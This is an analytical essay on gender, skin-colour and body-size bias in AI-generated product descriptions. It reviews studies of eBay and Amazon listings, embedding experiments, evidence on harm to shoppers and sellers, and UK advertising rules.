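Brands chose all of these names, but a language model can make a colour name more exclusionary by explaining it. Suppose a seller lists a second-hand bra with the title "T-Shirt Bra 34C Nude", "nude" in the colour field and "women" as the department. A model might write either of these sentences:

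1. "This T-shirt bra comes in a classic nude."
2. "The nude shade blends in with your skin, so it stays invisible under a white shirt."

The first sentence mostly repeats the seller's word, so annotators following Kelly and colleagues' guidelines would excuse it. A reader with dark skin still encounters the old norm, but that norm comes from the seller or the brand.

The second sentence adds a claim that the seller never made. If the bra is pale beige, the claim is roughly true for a woman with pale skin but false for a woman with brown skin, who may buy the bra and find that it shows through her shirt. Because "your" addresses every reader, the sentence assumes that the reader is pale. The sentence is both inaccurate and exclusionary. The exclusionary reading is more plausible here than it was for the medium dress, because "nude" has meant pale skin for so long.

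The model also has no information showing that the bra is beige. It could be one of Nubian Skin's brown bras, and then the promise would fail for pale women instead. The promise would be just as false, but it would hardly express a norm, since shops have not usually treated brown skin as the default.

Second-hand listings complicate this further. Stylist's *Marks & Spencer just changed this tiny detail on its bras* quotes a product page where the retailer explained that a bra once sold in "Nude" now came in "Almond", and that the packaging would take longer to change. Two sellers of that bra could therefore enter different colours, each copied accurately from the shop or the box. "Almond" is a weaker cue for a model to mention skin, but the model could still do so, and nobody has tested how much difference the name makes.

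### Lighter skin as a selling point

Kelly and colleagues cite earlier criticism of advertising that associates lighter skin with wealth and status. They also mention skin-lightening creams as an example of harmful products that persuasive text might lead people to buy, not because they found biased descriptions of them.

Studies have found the preference for lighter skin that such products appeal to. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (2026), a study of African American siblings, cites research on Indian matrimonial advertisements that estimated a penalty for women with darker skin. In *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*, Sehgal and Svirsky (2024) ran advertisements on Meta's platform in Brazil and the United States with photographs of lighter- and darker-skinned models. An advertiser would have had to spend $1,159 on advertisements with darker-skinned models to get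 the same engagement as from $1,000 spent on those with lighter-skinned models. A language model trained to write whatever draws the most clicks could therefore learn to favour light skin, even if nobody asked it to.

Whether a description of a cream is a stereotype depends on its wording. "Fades dark spots" is a factual claim about the product's effect on marks on the skin, whereas "for fairer, more beautiful skin" implies that lighter skin is better. "Brightening" is harder to classify because it can mean either less dull or lighter, so a search for the word would return both harmless and objectionable uses.

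### Skin-toned emoji in language models

Some evidence on how language models represent skin colour comes from emoji, which can have one of five skin tones or a default yellow. In *Digital Skin, Digital Bias*, Li, Meka and colleagues (2026) tested small open versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They compared embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent pieces of text, and didn't ask the models to write anything. Pieces of text with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

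One test used emoji for 82 roles that a person can have, mostly professions. For each role, Li and colleagues measured whether the light- or the dark-skinned version was closer to a set of "good" emoji than to a set of "bad" ones. They reported an average effect size, which for a single role is

d = (a − b) / SD(a, b)

where a and b are the scores of the light and dark versions and SD is their standard deviation. With only two scores, the standard deviation is half the distance between them, so d is always +2 or −2, however small the difference. The published averages fit this exactly. Gemma's average of 1.61, for instance, means that the light version came out ahead in 74 roles and the dark version in 8. The averages therefore show how many roles leaned each way but not how strongly.

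A second test compared the emoji with standard word lists on subjects such as careers, race and age. A positive score meant that lighter skin was associated with the more favourable words. A third test used a classifier to estimate how the negative sentiment for each role was divided among its six versions. An even split would give each version 16.7%.

| Model | Roles in which light skin was closer to "good" | Light versus dark skin on word lists | Share of negative sentiment: light / dark |
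|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 74 of 82 | −0.30 | 16.4% / 17.5% |
| Llama | 66 of 82 | −0.47 | 12.6% / 23.6% |
| Mistral | 11 of 82 | 0.20 | 15.5% / 20.4% |
| Qwen | 75 of 82 | 0.24 | 7.1% / 29.6% |

Gemma, Llama and Mistral each favoured one skin tone in the first test and the other in the second. Only Qwen favoured light skin in both. The third test was more consistent, with all four models giving the dark version more negative sentiment than the light one, although Gemma's difference is tiny. But Qwen gave the yellow default even more negative sentiment (35.7%), so the classifier was probably reacting to something besides skin colour. Mistral also splits the code for dark skin into five pieces and the codes for the other tones into two, which could affect its embeddings for purely technical reasons.

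An experiment with advertising images was similarly inconclusive for text. Every model shown Aghazadeh's altered pictures most often chose the ones of white people as more persuasive. Models given written descriptions of the images differed in which group they chose most often.

The emoji results make it plausible that a language model associates some value with skin colour, but they don't indicate which colour its product descriptions would favour. They also come from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A skin-toned emoji explicitly represents a person, whereas a model describing a foundation is given a shade name such as "ivory" or "espresso". A closer test would give the model two product records that differ only in shade name and compare how often it calls each shade flawless, natural or radiant.

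## How training data and catalogue categories produce these norms

When a model describes a size 4 dress as "a great fit for most", the size comes from the seller's record and the phrase comes from the model's training. The task of selling the dress also encourages such phrases. Many faults in product descriptions have a similar mix of causes.

Bias can enter a description by four routes. A researcher could test each one by changing only one thing.

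| Route | What it contributes | What to change | Sign that the route matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | Associations, such as girls with fashion | The text used for pre-training | The associations change |
| Fine-tuning on listings | The habits of existing shop copy | Compare one model before and after fine-tuning | A fault becomes more or less common |
| Catalogue fields | A label such as "men" or "regular" | Remove the field from the record | The phrase about gender or size disappears |
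| The instruction to sell | A reason to turn facts into benefits | Ask for a plain summary of the same record | The fact stays but the benefit disappears |

Kelly and colleagues came closest to such a test with their counterfactual pairs, in which they changed only the gender in a record. They showed that this field affects the wording, but they didn't test leaving it out.

These tests can't show what percentage of a fault each cause accounts for. In a hypothetical example, a model writes that a dress fits most women in 20% of its descriptions. The rate falls to 2% if the record has no size, and to 1% if the record has a size but the prompt asks for a plain summary. The two reductions, 18 and 19 points, add up to more than the original 20 because the phrase rarely appears without both a size in the record and a prompt that calls for praise. Any fault with joint causes would produce the same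 kind of overlap.

### Associations from general text

The eBay records for boys' and girls' jeans contained neither "toughest" nor "flattering". Changing the gender changed the models' wording, but the models must have learned in training which words go with which gender.

Chatbots make similar associations even when they aren't given a catalogue record or asked to sell anything. In December 2022, Pessach and Poblete (2024), in *Gender Representation Across Online Retail Products*, asked ChatGPT which toys help little girls develop skills and which help little boys. It suggested dolls, kitchen sets and craft kits for girls, and cars, action figures and sports equipment for boys. Asking about girls and boys separately invited a contrast, and the paper shows only one answer to each question, so the answers illustrate the association more than they measure it.

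Ordinary customers' writing contains gender associations too. Mishra, Mishra and Rathee (2019), in *Examining the Presence of Gender Bias in Customer Reviews Using Word Embedding*, trained word embeddings on 7.9 million Amazon reviews of film DVDs and 3.4 million Yelp reviews of restaurants. Words for women were more closely associated with negative qualities such as "fickle", "impulsive" and "homebound" than with positive ones such as "loyal" and "sensible", while the reverse was true for men. Some of this may come from film plots, since a reviewer who calls a heroine impulsive is describing a character rather than women in general, but the embeddings would contain the association either way.

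General text is hard to separate from retail text because a large sample of the web includes many shop pages. GPT-3.5 could have learned to call girls' jeans flattering from fashion magazines, online shops or both.

### What Amazon's listings contain

Pessach and Poblete, who both worked for Amazon, provide the best picture of what a model could learn from retail text. They collected the titles and descriptions of about 8.9 million products from Amazon's catalogue in June 2022. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so people presumably wrote almost all of this text.

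The sample contains only products whose titles name a gender or use an inclusive term such as "unisex" or "kids". The vast majority of Amazon's products do neither, so the shares below do not describe the whole catalogue.

| Title refers to | All products in the sample | Children's products |
|---|---|---|
| Women or girls only | 48% | 45% |
| Men or boys only | 25% | 19% |
| Both, or an inclusive term | 27% | 36% |

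These labels don't reliably show who uses a product. Among gender-labelled goods for adults, cameras and electronics were labelled for women more often than for men, but women probably don't buy most cameras. Sellers may add "for women" where they expect shoppers to assume the ordinary version is for men, and leave the ordinary version unlabelled.

The models in *The LLM Wears Prada* associated computer processors and other electronics with men. If they had learned about gender only from labels in listings like Amazon's, they should have associated electronics with women. The association with men therefore more likely comes from general text, although "electronics" is a broad category and the labelled products may be mostly accessories.

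Pessach and Poblete also looked for the words that most distinguished children's products for each group:

| Girls | Boys | Inclusive |
|---|---|---|
| princess, unicorn, doll, purse, fancy, jewelry | dinosaur, truck, construction, superhero, speed | educational toy, wooden, sensory, outdoor, learning |

Most of these words name a product or its theme. They show that sellers offer different products for girls and boys, but not that sellers describe the same product differently, as eBay's models did with the jeans. None of the published words that revealed the gender of the jeans appears on the lists for girls or boys.

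The skills that sellers attributed to toys are closer to sales language. The leading skills for girls' products included "compassion", "responsibility" and "empathy", while those for boys' products included "problem solving", "critical thinking" and "teamwork". The contrast is not clear-cut, because "creativity" was on the girls' list and "creative thinking" on the boys'. Differences in the toys could also explain some of the contrast, since a construction set has more to do with problem solving than a doll does.

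Gender was also linked to jobs in products for adults. "Nurse" was about 15 times as common in women's products as in men's, and "carpenter" about 30 times as common in men's as in women's.

### The word-embedding experiment

Pessach and Poblete trained word embeddings on the text of children's toys to find out whether a model would learn these patterns. They used Word2Vec, which derives each word's embedding from the words that appear near it. They trained one version on all the toys in the sample and the other on only the gender-inclusive ones.

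They compared the two versions with the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. For each gendered word, the test calculates

similarity to list A − similarity to list B

where A might contain beauty words such as "fashion" and B technical words such as "robotic". Suppose the result is 0.2 for "girl" and −0.2 for "boy". The gap of 0.4 means that "girl" leans towards beauty and "boy" towards technology. WEAT combines such gaps for a set of female and male words into one score. A score of zero means that neither gender is closer to either list than the other, and a larger score means a stronger association.

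Pessach and Poblete averaged three comparisons: social skills with science and engineering skills, beauty products with technical products, and "cute" adjectives with "cool" ones. The average was 1.17 for the version trained on all the toys and 0.60 for the version trained on inclusive text. The term "STEM toys" was 0.169 closer to one gender than to the other in the first version, and this difference fell to 0.039 in the second.

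The method itself produces part of the reduction. Inclusive listings often contain "boys and girls", so the two words appear in the same contexts and get similar embeddings. The inclusive text was also smaller, and embeddings trained on less text are less precise. Training a third version on a random sample the same size as the inclusive text would have shown how much of the reduction came from the wording.

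Perhaps more surprisingly, half of the association remained. This may be partly because the researchers sorted products by title, so a costume "for kids" could still have a description that mentioned only girls and princesses.

Word2Vec is much simpler than a language model and can't write a description. The experiment shows that the associations in toy listings are strong enough for even a simple program to learn, and that the choice of listings affects how strongly it learns them. Pessach and Poblete call the experiment a proof of concept.

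### Fine-tuning on existing listings

A marketplace that fine-tunes a model on listings like Amazon's would probably reinforce these associations. But fine-tuning isn't necessary for bias, since the general-purpose GPT-3.5 produced all six faults that Kelly and colleagues describe.

It is unclear whether fine-tuning made things worse at eBay. The fine-tuned model used phrases about body size more often than GPT-3.5, and the difference was about six times what chance would typically produce. It also used more phrases such as "made for men", but its calls to action differed less between men's and women's products than GPT-3.5's did.

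The products and dates also differed, and the fine-tuned model may have been built on a model unlike GPT-3.5. Kelly and colleagues say only that it was trained on e-commerce-specific data, which may not have included sellers' descriptions. A fair test would give the same records to one model before and after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning could also create a feedback loop. Since 2023, sellers have published many descriptions written by models, and a marketplace that trains on recent listings will train partly on this text. If models overuse a phrase such as "all shapes and sizes", it will appear more often in the next model's training data. Older listings, such as those from 2022, avoid this problem but contain the biases of human sellers.

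### The fields in a catalogue

The catalogue record in the prompt also reflects assumptions about people, because the catalogue's designers decide which genders and sizes a seller can enter. The eBay values below come from Kelly and colleagues. Google Merchant Center is the service shops use to send product data to Google, and schema.org is a shared vocabulary for labelling information on web pages.

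| Catalogue | Gender | Size type |
|---|---|---|
| eBay | Men or women for adult clothing | Regular; plus for women; big and tall for men |
| Google Merchant Center | Male, female or unisex | Regular, petite, plus, tall, big or maternity |
| schema.org | Text or a listed gender, with "male", "female" and "unisex" as examples | Regular, plus, petite, husky, misses and others, or text |

These fields have practical uses. According to Google's *Gender [gender]*, shoppers use the gender value to filter products, and Google combines it with size and age group to standardise the sizes it displays. A shop that dropped the field would need another way to distinguish a men's medium from a women's medium.

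Words for clothing sizes can also come to describe people. According to Schema.org's entry for *sizeGroup*, the fashion industry uses size groups to define "size segments and suggested audiences". The permitted values in its *WearableSizeGroupEnumeration* mix body shape with age and gender, as in "plus", "infants" and "boys". Kelly and colleagues accept "regular" as a description of a shirt but not of the woman who wears it. A catalogue that defines "regular" partly by its audience blurs this distinction before a model writes anything. Schema.org's list probably has little direct influence, since Google counted fewer than 1,000 web domains using it in July 2026.

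Colour fields are more open. On eBay, colour is an optional aspect, and the published records include values such as "silver" and "multicolor". Google's *Color [color]* prohibits entries that aren't colours, such as "mens" and "N/A", as well as codes such as "#fff000". "Nude" would presumably pass because it is a common colour name, even though it has usually meant a pale beige. In a free-text field, the norms come from whoever fills it in rather than from the designer of a closed list.

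Models sometimes copy these inputs directly. Kelly and colleagues tested this with deliberately toxic or profane records. Toxic language appeared in up to 2% of GPT-3.5's descriptions for certain records and up to 3% of the internal model's, and most of it repeated words from the titles. But copying can't explain every case. In the annotation guidelines, the record for a 2007 issue of Playboy contains no insult, but the sample description uses a sexual slur for women. The title seems to have been enough to trigger a slur learned in training, much as "girls" was enough to trigger "flattering".

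### Forced choices, defaults and missing categories

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classification systems ranging from the international list of diseases to racial categories under apartheid. They argue that every category favours some points of view and silences others, which is unavoidable and not always bad, and that people stop noticing categories once these become routine. Their argument applies to a catalogue's department field, which looks like a plain fact about a garment although somebody had to choose its values.

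A forced choice occurs when a seller must pick one of the available values. Google requires a gender for clothing and accessories in its free listings, and for Shopping ads in six countries, including the United States and Britain. A seller of a plain woollen hat must therefore choose male, female or unisex. Google makes the field optional for some small items, such as keychains, shoelaces and tie clips.

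Software may set the gender value instead. WebAppick's *Dynamically Add Gender to Google Product Feed* explains that WooCommerce, a program for running online shops, rarely stores gender in the form Google expects. WebAppick's tool lets a shop write rules that derive the value from other data, such as a category name. A rule might label everything in a category called "Dad gifts" as "male". If a description generator later used that value, its text would match the record, and a researcher comparing the two would see no unsupported assumption.

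Google's *Size type [size_type]* warns sellers that Google will treat a blank field as "regular" by default, which could mislead shoppers. If a seller lists a size 24 dress and skips the field, Google will class the dress as regular. In this vocabulary, a garment is regular unless somebody marks it as plus, petite or tall.

Shop software can fill in other fields too. ShopBase's *Understand Default Color and Default Size for Product feeds* describes how a shop can automatically add a colour and size to products that lack them, because Google wants complete data for clothes. A default size of "medium" would then look the same as one the seller had entered. These defaults go into data for Google, and there is no evidence that eBay's models received anything similar. But if a generator writes from such a feed, annotators who excuse wording because it comes from the product record would also excuse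 wording that comes from a default.

Google's gender field has no value for clothes designed for nonbinary people. Google instead suggests adding terms such as "Non-binary fit" to the title or description, where shoppers can find them by searching but can't filter by them. The required gender field will still contain "male", "female" or "unisex", and a model would have to reconcile that value with the added term. *Enum Gender* lists a further value, "Unspecified", for developers who use Google's programming interface, but it means only that the gender is unknown.

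"Unisex" partly fills the gap, and for a scarf it may be all a shopper needs. It works less well for a fitted jacket, because it implies that the same cut suits everybody. A measurement in inches would be more informative than any of the three gender values.

### The instruction to sell

Many faults appear when a model turns a product fact into a benefit. "Made for women's regular sizes" repeats a catalogue term, while "ideal for regular-sized women" applies that term to the wearer. Sales copy encourages this change because a benefit has to be for someone, which leads the writer to mention a person.

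The instruction to sell a garment makes claims about fit more likely but doesn't require them. For example, the description of an XS pencil skirt in the annotation guidelines praises the skirt's elegance and urges the reader to buy it, but mentions the size only once, as a plain fact.

Asking a model for sales copy probably matters less for gender stereotypes, since ChatGPT recommended different toys for girls and boys without being asked to sell anything. If a marketplace asked for plain summaries, "a great fit for most" would probably disappear, but a model might still include different details for men's and women's jackets. Comparing summaries with sales copy for the same counterfactual pairs would test this prediction.

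### Whether models mirror retail or amplify it

Kelly and colleagues write that the stereotypes in their data reflect existing trends in online marketing, citing Pessach and Poblete. This partly supports the defence that the models only reflect how shops already describe products. Amazon's sellers label dolls and jewellery for girls, and eBay's models assigned both to women or girls. The resemblance is clear, but it doesn't show whether the models stereotype more than sellers do, less, or equally often.

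A model mirrors retail writing if a fault is about as common in its descriptions as in human-written descriptions of the same items, and amplifies the fault if it is more common in the model's descriptions. Kelly and colleagues measured the rate in generated descriptions on eBay. Pessach and Poblete studied mostly human-written text on Amazon, but they counted different things about different products, so their results can't be used as the human-written rate in this comparison.

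One example suggests less stereotyping, though a single product isn't enough to show a pattern. In Amazon's listings, toy vehicles were among the toys most often labelled for boys alone. The eBay guidelines include a Matchbox Porsche whose record doesn't specify a gender, and the model recommended it to "boys and girls who love collecting toy cars". This wording omits nonbinary children but is more inclusive than many toy-car listings on Amazon.

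*Machine Generated Product Advertisements* (Ghosh, 2024) compared human-written descriptions of 100 products with versions by four models on qualities such as readability, persuasiveness and emotional appeal. ChatGPT 4 did best. The design was suitable, but the study did not cover gender or body size, and 100 products would be too few for most of these faults. A researcher would need about 1,000 descriptions of each kind to have a good chance of distinguishing a rate of 14% from one of 10%.

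Amplification is plausible because of how models choose words. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. If a word has probability p, the model uses it with a probability proportional to

p^(1/T)

Suppose a model has learned that descriptions of girls' jeans use "cute" 60% of the time and "tough" 40% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it keeps these proportions. At 0.5, "cute" rises to 69%, and near zero the model nearly always chooses it. A marketplace that lowers the temperature to make its descriptions more predictable could therefore exaggerate sellers' modest preference for "cute" until almost every description uses it.

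*The LLM Wears Prada* tests for amplification in retail, although it examines models' guesses about shoppers rather than descriptions. It compares the models' gender associations to men's and women's actual purchases. As before, positive values indicate a lean towards women.

| Product | Actual purchases | Models' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bras | 1.63 | 2.36 (Gemma) |
| Craft hoop frames | 1.51 | 0 to 0.13 (all models) |
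| Medical supplies | −1.21 | 0.28 (Gemma) |
| DVD players | 1.83 | −1.08 (Gemma) |

Gemma exaggerated the association for bras and reversed it for medical supplies and DVD players, while all the models barely reproduced the one for craft frames. Only the first of these errors is amplification, and even that may come from the task. If four out of five bra buyers are women, the best guess for each buyer is "woman", so a model that makes the best guess each time will label all five as women. Its guesses will then look more stereotyped than the purchases, even if it has learned the true proportions.

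Stories about talking animals allow a closer comparison between people and models. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six models to continue a line in which an animal of unstated gender says it must go somewhere. The models produced 23,800 stories across four destinations. An earlier survey had given 1,327 readers of The Pudding a nearly identical task, with the river as the only destination.

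| Writer | Neutral pronoun or animal's name | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |
| Models, river | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 92% |
| Models, all destinations | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. Given the same destination, the models wrote about male animals less often than people did, and about female animals far less often. They were gender-neutral more often than people overall, but more male-biased when they did choose a gender. Whether this counts as amplification depends on which of the two a researcher measures.

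The choice of human baseline also matters. *'Virtually Absent': AI Models Practically Erase Female Characters From Kids' Stories* (Nield, 2026) compares the models' stories with 300 popular children's books. Male animals were twice as common as female ones in the books and nearly 19 times as common in the models' stories. In stories made up by readers, the ratio was about three to one, and University of Washington (2026) notes that this male bias was stronger than in the books. A model could therefore amplify the bias of published text without being more biased than people who make up a story on the spot, though these models were more biased than both.

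Temperature made little difference to the stories, so it can't be the main explanation there. The models also differed greatly. In OLMo 3's stories, 11.5% of the animals were male, compared with 40.2% in GPT-4o's and 65.2% in GPT-5.1's. Finkley and colleagues think post-training probably explains part of this difference, as developers may have taught some models to avoid gender when it is ambiguous.

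An article in Daily Maverick (2026) gives a simpler explanation, that models reproduce the average pattern of human writing. It reports that generated stories gave women psychological depth and men a "trajectory". Averaging may explain these plots, but it is hard to see how it explains the missing female animals. Product descriptions could also differ from human copy in either direction, and the size of the difference could vary by model.

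## Whether biased product copy does harm, and what the law covers

The case that these faults harm people runs as follows:

1. Generated descriptions often contain biased wording.
2. Shoppers notice the wording, or absorb it without noticing.
3. It changes how they see themselves or others, or it hurts them to read it.
4. So many people shop online that even a small effect on each of them matters.

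Nobody appears to have tested directly whether biased AI-generated product copy does harm, by showing shoppers descriptions with and without bias and measuring what changed. Most of the evidence comes from studies of human-made material such as toy labels, television and packaging.

### How often shoppers meet the wording

If a share p of descriptions contains a fault, a shopper who reads n of them has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of seeing it at least once. eBay's internal model used body-size phrases such as "all shapes and sizes" at a rate of 14.3%, which gives a shopper a 54% chance of seeing one after five clothing descriptions and a 95% chance after twenty. The model assumed a gender without any basis in the record, as in "man cave", in 45 of 50,000 cases, so a shopper would have to read about 770 descriptions for a 50% chance of seeing this fault. The argument that such copy harms shoppers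 therefore has a much stronger starting point for body-size phrases than for assumed genders.

Kelly and colleagues cite a worldwide total of more than 2.7 billion online shoppers, over a third of whom shop at least weekly. Many shoppers may look only at the photographs, the size and the price, so these figures may overstate how many people read biased product copy.

### Whether readers notice or absorb it

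Readers often disagree with researchers about what counts as a stereotype. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) had 80 people judge whether everyday objects were stereotypically associated with women, men or neither. Only 13 of the 80 objects, including handbags and ties, were judged stereotypical by more than half of the people asked about them. None of the 12 people who judged microwaves linked them with women, and two linked them with men. Kelly and colleagues counted it as stereotyping when eBay's models marketed microwaves to women, but many shoppers might not have noticed a stereotype.

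A reader can still absorb an association without recognising it. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) found no sign that people are more careful with text from a machine. They showed Spanish speakers biased statements from Google's autocomplete, mixed with unbiased facts that people had written. Telling participants that some of the material was AI-generated changed neither their agreement nor their reaction times. Serrano and colleagues suggest that readers may examine AI text less closely than human text, but the result fits better with readers examining both equally closely. It also doesn't show that anyone came to believe the statements.

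There is stronger evidence that bias passes from a model into people's own writing. In an experiment reported in *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), 123 university students each wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate. The graduates' biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some used a neutral AI assistant, and some used an assistant secretly instructed to follow gender stereotypes. A classifier measured the share of sentences that presented the graduate as independent or ambitious.

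| Students' help | Gap in favour of male graduates |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points |
| Neutral assistant | 3.2 points |
| Biased assistant | 24.2 points |

The biased assistant widened the gap by making the plans for women less ambitious, while those for men hardly changed. But the students resemble sellers who edit a generated draft more than shoppers who read one, and they may have accepted the assistant's text without coming to believe it. The researchers also made the assistant far more biased than an ordinary one. The gap was smaller among students who used the neutral assistant than among those who wrote alone, which is weak evidence that generated text could reduce bias. But with about 20 essays for each gender in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

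### Whether it changes how people see themselves or others

The closest experiments on readers found hurt feelings but no significant change in beliefs or attitudes. Wang and colleagues asked 600 people to search a photo album and imagine it was on their own phone. For some participants, the search mistakenly found ovens in pictures of women, for example. Others saw the same mistake with men, or a neutral mistake such as bowls in pictures of women. Participants then answered questions about their beliefs and attitudes, and tagged and captioned images. The groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures after correction for multiple comparisons.

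In another experiment, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found such errors, from 0 to 9. On average, they rated stereotyped errors 0.62 points above neutral ones. The difference was 1.06 points among women. Among men it was 0.18, which could be due to chance. In a follow-up, 300 people reported whether the errors made them feel upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed, and the differences were 0.67 points for women and 0.33 for men.

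If product copy works the same way, a woman might dislike reading that a baby bottle is "a must-have for any mom" without changing how she thinks about mothers. The dislike is itself a harm, though apparently a mild one, and the experimenters prompted it by asking about harm. Wang and colleagues also caution that a single session can't detect effects that might take years of exposure to build up.

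Hurt feelings are also an unreliable guide to what a shop should change. Participants thought errors involving things people wear, such as lipstick, were worse when the program put them on men than on women, and the difference was larger among male participants. Wang and colleagues suggest that threatened masculinity or transphobia could explain this, and argue that designers should give such reactions less weight. A description that recommended a skirt to everyone might upset more people than one that mentioned only women, even though it would be less stereotyped.

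**Children and gender labels.** Explicit labels can affect what young children like. Yeung and Wong (2018), in *Gender Labels on Gender-Neutral Colors*, tested 126 kindergarten children in Hong Kong with yellow and green, which a pilot test had found neutral. An experimenter told 64 of the children that yellow was for girls and green for boys, and gave the other 62 no label. The labels widened the difference between girls' and boys' colour preferences. The children also did a puzzle in one of the two colours. They did no worse when the colour was the one labelled for the other gender, but boys who had heard the labels did better than boys who had not.

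An adult gave these children the label in person. A five-year-old is unlikely to read a shop page, so product copy would have to reach the child through whoever buys the toy. *Not All Math Activities Are Equal in Terms of Gender Stereotypes* offers some evidence for this route. Adults saw the same picture of toy bears, but the skill the toy was said to support varied. When that skill was spatial reasoning, they thought parents would be more likely to buy the bears for sons than for daughters. Words like "toughest" and "flattering" might similarly change whom a pair of jeans seems to be for. But the participants were predicting what other people would buy, and men and women did not differ in how much they themselves liked the "spatial" bears.

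The best objection is that children's preferences already differ greatly. In *How Large Are Gender Differences in Toy Preferences?*, Davis and Hines (2020) combined 75 studies and found that boys and girls differed by at least 1.6 standard deviations in their liking for boy-related and girl-related toys. If preferences are normally distributed, a gap of that size means the average boy likes boy-related toys more than about 95% of girls do. One sentence on a shop page can't add much to that. However, the size of the gap doesn't show what caused it, and years of labels may have contributed.

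**Objectifying language and body image.** *Gender and Media Representations* summarises objectification theory, which holds that women who live among sexualised images learn to view themselves as objects, and that this leads to shame and anxiety about their bodies and raises their risk of depression and eating disorders. *Sexualizing Media Use and Self-Objectification* (Karsay, Knoll and Matthes, 2017) combined 50 independent studies of women and men and found a correlation of 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.23) between using sexualising media and viewing oneself as an object. The association was stronger for online media and video games than for television.

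A correlation of 0.19 means media use accounts for about 3.6% of the variation between people. Some of the underlying studies were experiments, but others only observed an association, which may arise partly because people who already worry about their looks seek out such media. More importantly, a video that lingers on a woman's body is a much stronger stimulus than the phrase "show off your curvy silhouette". The meta-analysis makes it plausible that such phrases have a small effect, but it can't be used to estimate its size.

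If vanity sizing works as manufacturers hope, the number on a label can affect how a shopper feels about her body. A phrase like "Ideal for regular-sized women" is more explicit, so it might hurt more, or shoppers might dismiss it as sales talk. No published experiment appears to have compared the effects of such phrases with those of size numbers.

### Small effects and large numbers

A copywriter's unsupported claim may spoil one description, but MarTech's *Risks of AI-generated creative* points out that an automated system connected to a product feed can repeat the claim in thousands of descriptions, advertisements and emails. Across hundreds of millions of listings, an effect too small to detect in an experiment with 600 people could still matter.

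Human sellers also write at scale, though, and what counts against the models is only the harm they add. A simple estimate is

added harm = N × h × (p₁ − p₂)

where N is the number of descriptions that people read, h is the average harm from one biased description, p₁ is the share of generated descriptions with the fault and p₂ is the share of human-written ones. Suppose shoppers read 100 million descriptions. If 14% of generated texts and 10% of human ones have the fault, the models add 4 million biased descriptions. If the human rate is 18%, they remove 4 million. Since nobody has measured p₂ for eBay's products, a large N can't settle even whether the models do more harm than good.

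The uniformity of biased copy is a better reason for concern than the total amount. Ten thousand sellers will make many different assumptions about their buyers, but a single model writing for all of them may repeat the same one. A woman who wears a size 24 would then find copy in shop after shop implying that her body is unusual. If repeated exposure has a cumulative effect, one would expect to find it in cases like this.

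### Harm to sellers

eBay's models used fewer calls to action for women's products, and Kelly and colleagues argue that less persuasive descriptions could lead to fewer sales for some groups.

The loss is probably small. If a call to action raised sales by 10%, which is a generous assumption, GPT-3.5's gap of 5.5 points would mean that otherwise identical women's goods sold about 0.5% less. Buyers may even benefit from seeing fewer calls to action, since persuasive text may lead people to buy things they don't want or can't afford, as Kelly and colleagues warn.

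Gendered labels could cost a seller sales. In the calculator experiment by Kim and colleagues, the label "for women" cut the share of women who chose the purple calculator from 51% to 24%, according to Acumen, a South African business magazine. Those women could take the green calculator instead. Someone who wants a particular second-hand dress has no unlabelled copy to switch to, so "designed for women" probably costs its seller far fewer sales.

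Overstated claims about fit can cost sellers money through returns. A buyer who believes that stretch jeans suit "bodies of all shapes and sizes" may send them back, and the seller may have to pay for postage and sell them again. Even so, sellers might have little financial reason to remove such claims, even if they mislead some buyers. If, to use invented figures, a seller earns $15 on each pair that a buyer keeps and loses $10 on each return, the claim increases profit once it brings in more than two lasting sales for every three returns. No study appears to have compared return rates for descriptions with and without such phrases.

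### What the law covers

As of December 2026, the rules most relevant to product copy differ greatly in what they regulate:

| Rule | Does it reach a product description? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| UK advertising code, rule 4.9 | Yes, if a business is selling | Normally the seller |
| Consumer law on misleading claims | Yes, if the claim could change a buyer's decision | The business that makes the claim |
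| California's law on toy sections | No, only displays in physical shops | Large department stores |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but it regulates marking rather than bias | Mainly the provider of the AI system |

In the UK, the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the code for non-broadcast advertising, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces it. Since June 2019, rule 4.9 has prohibited gender stereotypes that are "likely to cause harm, or serious or widespread offence". The code is self-regulatory, and the ASA can order a business to withdraw an advertisement but can't fine the business.

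The rule applies to shop pages. In March 2026, an Amazon listing for a radiator shelf included a picture with the words "Girls can also install it easily". The ASA took "girls" to mean women in general and decided that the sentence presented putting up shelves as a man's job and a woman's success at it as surprising. It upheld the complaint on 27 May 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). The seller said it had only meant that the shelf was easy for beginners, and changed similar wording elsewhere to "even for beginners". The ASA had earlier objected to the words "even women can weld well" in an advertisement for a laser welding tool.

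Most of the wording in eBay's descriptions is milder, and much of it would probably pass. CAP's advice allows advertisements to feature only one gender and to show people in stereotypical roles, but they are a problem when they suggest that a role always belongs to one gender or is the only option for that gender. "A must-have for any mom" associates mothers with feeding a baby but doesn't imply that fathers never do it. Advertisements for children's products may target boys or girls, as the track pants description did, but must not explicitly convey that a product is inappropriate for the other gender, so "designed exclusively for boys" would be riskier.

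The advice also warns against suggesting that happiness depends on having an idealised body shape. "Show off your curves" doesn't suggest this. The body-image cases in ASA's *International Women's Day 2026* (2026) are more serious and include an advertisement that urged new mothers to lose weight soon after giving birth.

The ASA also judges one advertisement at a time. It can compare men and women within a single advertisement, as when it ruled against a Volkswagen commercial that contrasted adventurous men with a woman in a caring role. But it would have no reason to object to describing boys' jeans as "toughest" or girls' jeans as "flattering", because the stereotype appears only when someone compares the two descriptions.

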